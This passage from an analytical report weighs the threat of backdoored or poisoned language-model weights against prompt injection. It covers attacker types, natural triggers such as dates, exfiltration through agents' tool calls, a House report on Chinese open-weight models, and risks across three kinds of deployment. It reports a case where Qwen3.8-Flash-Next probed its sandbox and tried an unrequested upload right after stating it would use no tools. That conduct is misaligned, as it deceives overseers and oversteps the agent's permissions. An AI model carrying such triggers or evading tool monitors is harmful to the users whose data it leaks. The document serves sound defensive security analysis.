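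| Supplier of fine-tuning data or traces | A dataset that someone trains on | Companies building one kind of agent | In ordinary requests or documents | Private records and a way to send them out | No public case |
| Publisher of an altered checkpoint | An account on a model site | Whoever downloads the model | A date, a topic or a keyword in a file | Web access or a command line | Fake models with malware or tampered chat templates, but no known weight backdoor |
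| Insider or intruder | Write access to the stored weights | One chosen organisation | A date, or a request the attacker sends | Whatever the organisation's agent already has | OpenAI's agents found credentials that could alter some hosted models, but there is no sign they altered any |
| Hosting or conversion service | Customers' requests, or the files they will run | Its own customers | A date, or another customer's request | None to read requests, but the agent's own tools to act | A government warning about relay services, and accidental leaks in compressed models |
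| The model's own developer | Full control of training | Everyone, narrowed by the trigger | In almost any form | Whatever the user's agent has | Suspicious behaviour in some Chinese models, with no proof of intent |

### What the attacker gains

Küchler and colleagues altered a model's graph so that one customer could read another's answers. This is the clearest demonstration of real escalation across a boundary. A backdoored model that restores locked accounts would also cross a boundary, but nobody has demonstrated this on a working system.

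Most of the attacks on agents misuse permissions that the owner has already granted. These include Kerkoporta, Lazarus, SilentCall, Back-Reveal and the attack through poisoned web text. Misuse can be more harmful than escalation, since a program running under a developer's account can usually do more damage than a customer who can read strangers' chats. It can also lead to escalation if the agent finds a key to another system, but none of these experiments used a stolen key.

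In a third group of attacks, the model leaks data without taking any action, by outputting its system prompt or questions from its training data, or by storing training examples in its weights.

Backdoors that remove refusals, inflate a score or put a flaw in code can lead to privilege escalation or data exfiltration only once someone relies on the result. Truong-Le and colleagues similarly exclude from their review of attacks on agents any attack whose only effect is an undesirable text response.

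### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept every experimental result so far and still think that poisoned weights deserve little attention:

1. Prompt injection and ordinary malware can do the same harm more cheaply.
2. Someone who poisons a model can't choose who will run it.
3. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that used a backdoor in a model's weights.
4. Security teams should therefore spend their time on other threats.

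The claim about cost is mostly right, and a prompt injection can be as little as a single email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) says attackers are already exploiting agents' tools and the outside software they connect to. The recent work on model backdoors that it highlights consists of experiments.

Counts of published attacks support the sceptic less than they seem to. Attacks on tools make up the largest share of the 284 attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues collected. But only eight of the 186 candidate sources they found were mainly about data leaks and backdoors in agents, and they kept three of those. The totals partly reflect what researchers study and how the reviewers searched.

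The difference in cost is also smaller than it looks, because the makers of fake models already know how to attract downloads and could add a backdoor for little extra money. However, they would still make money sooner from malware.

The choice of victim matters more for some attackers' goals than for others. Suppose 10,000 people download an altered model, 2% of them connect it to private files and the web, and the trigger fires for half of those. The attacker then has 100 victims, which might satisfy a thief who will take anyone's passwords. A spy who wants one company's files succeeds only if that company is among the 100. Neither an insider nor a developer whose model the company already uses has this problem.

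The lack of confirmed cases doesn't rule out a few careful attacks.

### What a backdoor offers that cheaper attacks don't

A prompt injection usually stops working when someone removes the text that carries it, whereas a backdoor lasts as long as the company keeps the model, and some models are slow to replace. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the food delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If a company found a backdoor in such a system, it would have to switch the system off or tightly restrict it until the model was replaced. DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, so persistence matters much more for some systems than for others.

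Naturally occurring triggers are a bigger advantage. Prompt injection works only if the attacker can get text in front of the agent. A poisoner may not need to, because some attacks rely on what is already in the unmodified input, as Fendley and colleagues point out. Pogorelec describes an example of Lazarus in which a change of date sets off the payload during a routine task. If an agent reads only a company's internal files, prompt injection, the sceptic's easier alternative, becomes difficult and may be unavailable, but a change of date can still set off the payload.

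A backdoor in one widely reused checkpoint could spread to many products at once. Alibaba released the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 24 August 2026, and people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times by late October (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Companies also build new models on old ones. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide which models a product depends on and what behaviour it inherited from them.

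This reach is mainly available to the original developer, or to an intruder who alters the official release, because a stranger's altered copy starts with no users. A backdoor may also be lost when a new model is trained on the original's outputs. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A new model trained on its outputs said the evidence showed that the camps existed. But CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers shared R1's tendency to write insecure code.

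A successful attack does more damage when the agent has broad permissions, but this is equally true of prompt injection, so it doesn't by itself give an attacker a reason to prefer poisoned weights. Broad permissions matter more when combined with a natural trigger, because an attacker who gains a command line and cloud credentials may need only one success in a year.

The sceptic's advice on spending may also make less practical difference than it seems to. Most backdoors in agents act by writing tool calls, which a monitor outside the model can detect, as one did for every upload in the *SilentCall* experiment. Chu's argument that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer therefore doesn't apply to most of these backdoors. A team that restricts an agent's tools because of prompt injection also gets some protection against poisoned weights.

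The argument that attackers have easier options than model poisoning is persuasive for a small firm whose agent reads strangers' emails all day. It is much weaker for a bank or defence contractor whose agents read only internal files, because these organisations attract patient attackers and give them fewer easy ways in.

### The House report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, have made the most prominent recent case against trusting a model's developer. On 20 November 2026, they published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They argue that a model is harder to trace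 than equipment, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product.

Their evidence that American companies use these models is strong, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives many of the figures:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
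- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as costing at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
- Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading public model site over the previous year.

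The download figure is the weakest of these, because automated systems also download models and many people try a model without going on to use it regularly. Even so, a backdoor in a popular Chinese model could clearly reach many Americans.

The evidence that such a backdoor exists is much weaker. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation that focused on where the models and their data came from, how companies acquired them, and whether their makers had copied American models. Its security finding, that the models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", describes a possibility and doesn't identify a backdoor.

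According to Bot Mutiny's summary, that finding relies partly on research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is at least relevant to backdoors. The other main evidence is that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can write complete software exploits, and that someone could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That is a reason to worry about people using the model to attack others, but it is not evidence that the model attacks its own users. Nor is the foreword's account of break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

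The chairmen's report also has a classified annex, which could contain stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) reported in August that the news site Rest of World had found no publicly documented backdoor in any major Chinese model.

### Two suspicious cases from October 2026

Two findings published shortly before the House report look more like backdoors. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. If the usual rate were 20%, a 19% relative increase would raise it to about 24%.

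A saboteur would get little from such a small effect, because most of the contractor's code would be no worse than anyone else's. As with DeepSeek-R1, the model may have picked up an unintended association. People can easily read more into these results than the researchers do. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, raises the possibility of intent in its title, although CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely.

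*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes the other case, in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted an upload during a routine security task. The task was to write a rule for detecting malware. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. Just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools, it tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet.

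Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere retried it. Researchers quoted in the press think a leftover from training is more likely than espionage. That seems right, because the text was worthless and the destination could be traced directly to the developer. If the model had learned from tasks that ended with saving a file to Alibaba's storage, it might occasionally repeat that step.

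Even an accidental upload could expose a real file on a machine with ordinary internet access, so a company has reason to block it either way. Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells models to companies that worry about security. Cornelißen reports that Alibaba had not commented by the day after Cohere published its account.

### The case for the models' users and makers

Companies choose these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not paid any Chinese developer. According to IANS, Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Hosting a model this way doesn't remove a backdoor, but it lets the company control what the model can reach. A company with the weights can also inspect them, which it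 can't do with a model it only rents.

Open-weight models can be useful for security work too. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to detect and respond to a break-in by agents from the American company OpenAI.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies as saying that companies always ignore security to cut costs. That is a fair warning about companies that download a model and never test it, but it applies to cheap models from anywhere.

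Chinese developers can point out that they have businesses to protect, since a confirmed backdoor would probably drive away many of a developer's foreign customers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of these developers, with different commercial strategies. Chinese state media make a more political defence. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that the inquiry reflects American anxiety about losing technological dominance and would raise costs for US companies. In the same newspaper, Gao and Huang's *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026) argues that the US campaign will backfire.

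China's government has made similar accusations against an American developer. CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports an allegation that the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. The alleged behavior involves the software around the model, so it wouldn't be model poisoning even if the allegation were true.

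A government could order a developer to plant a backdoor, or place someone inside the company to do it, whatever the developer's commercial motives. Developers could hide a backdoor better than anyone else because they control every stage of training and can test the result for as long as they like. But using it widely would risk exposing it, so the most plausible backdoor has a very rare trigger and a few valuable targets. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find it.

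The chairmen want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. Excluding these models makes some sense for the few organisations a foreign government would most like to attack, but it would not protect anyone from an American model that a criminal has altered. Their proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, would help buyers in both cases if the seller fills it in honestly.

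### Three deployments

Users of a **hosted chatbot** don't choose the checkpoint, so someone who publishes an altered copy is a threat only if the company running the chatbot downloads it. The more serious attackers are the hosting service and anyone who can get into it, who may be able to read conversations directly or load a graph that mixes customers' answers. Web text is a much smaller worry if the chatbot has no tools, because it then can't run a malicious command.

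In a large service, a backdoor with visible effects is also risky for an attacker, and a silent leak could last longer. At 80,000 exchanges a day, the volume Airbnb reports for its assistant, a false trigger rate of only 0.001% would cause a misfire about every 30 hours.

For a **self-hosted assistant with company data**, the attackers who matter most are those who publish altered checkpoints or convert the model to another format. The company chooses which file to run, so it can avoid most of this risk by using the official release and checking that it is genuine. If it fine-tunes the model, whoever supplied the training data is also a potential attacker. Insiders are the next concern, particularly if many employees can replace the model but few can read everything the assistant can. A hostile model developer matters mainly to companies whose secrets a government would want.

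A **coding agent with shell access** is exposed to nearly all of these attackers, because any of them could gain remote code execution by having it run one short command. If the agent uses a downloaded model, altered copies are again the most likely source of a backdoor. If it uses a commercial model, the user depends on how well the provider protects its weights and screens its training data. The user may not know which developer to worry about, as Cursor's customers found with Composer 2.

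Poisoned web text also matters more for coding agents than for the other two deployments, because programmers often type file paths that could act as triggers. This attack is still less likely than an altered download because of the amount of poison it requires. For an agent that reads strangers' code, prompt injection is still more likely than either attack, but outsiders have far fewer chances to inject anything if the agent works only on a company's private code.
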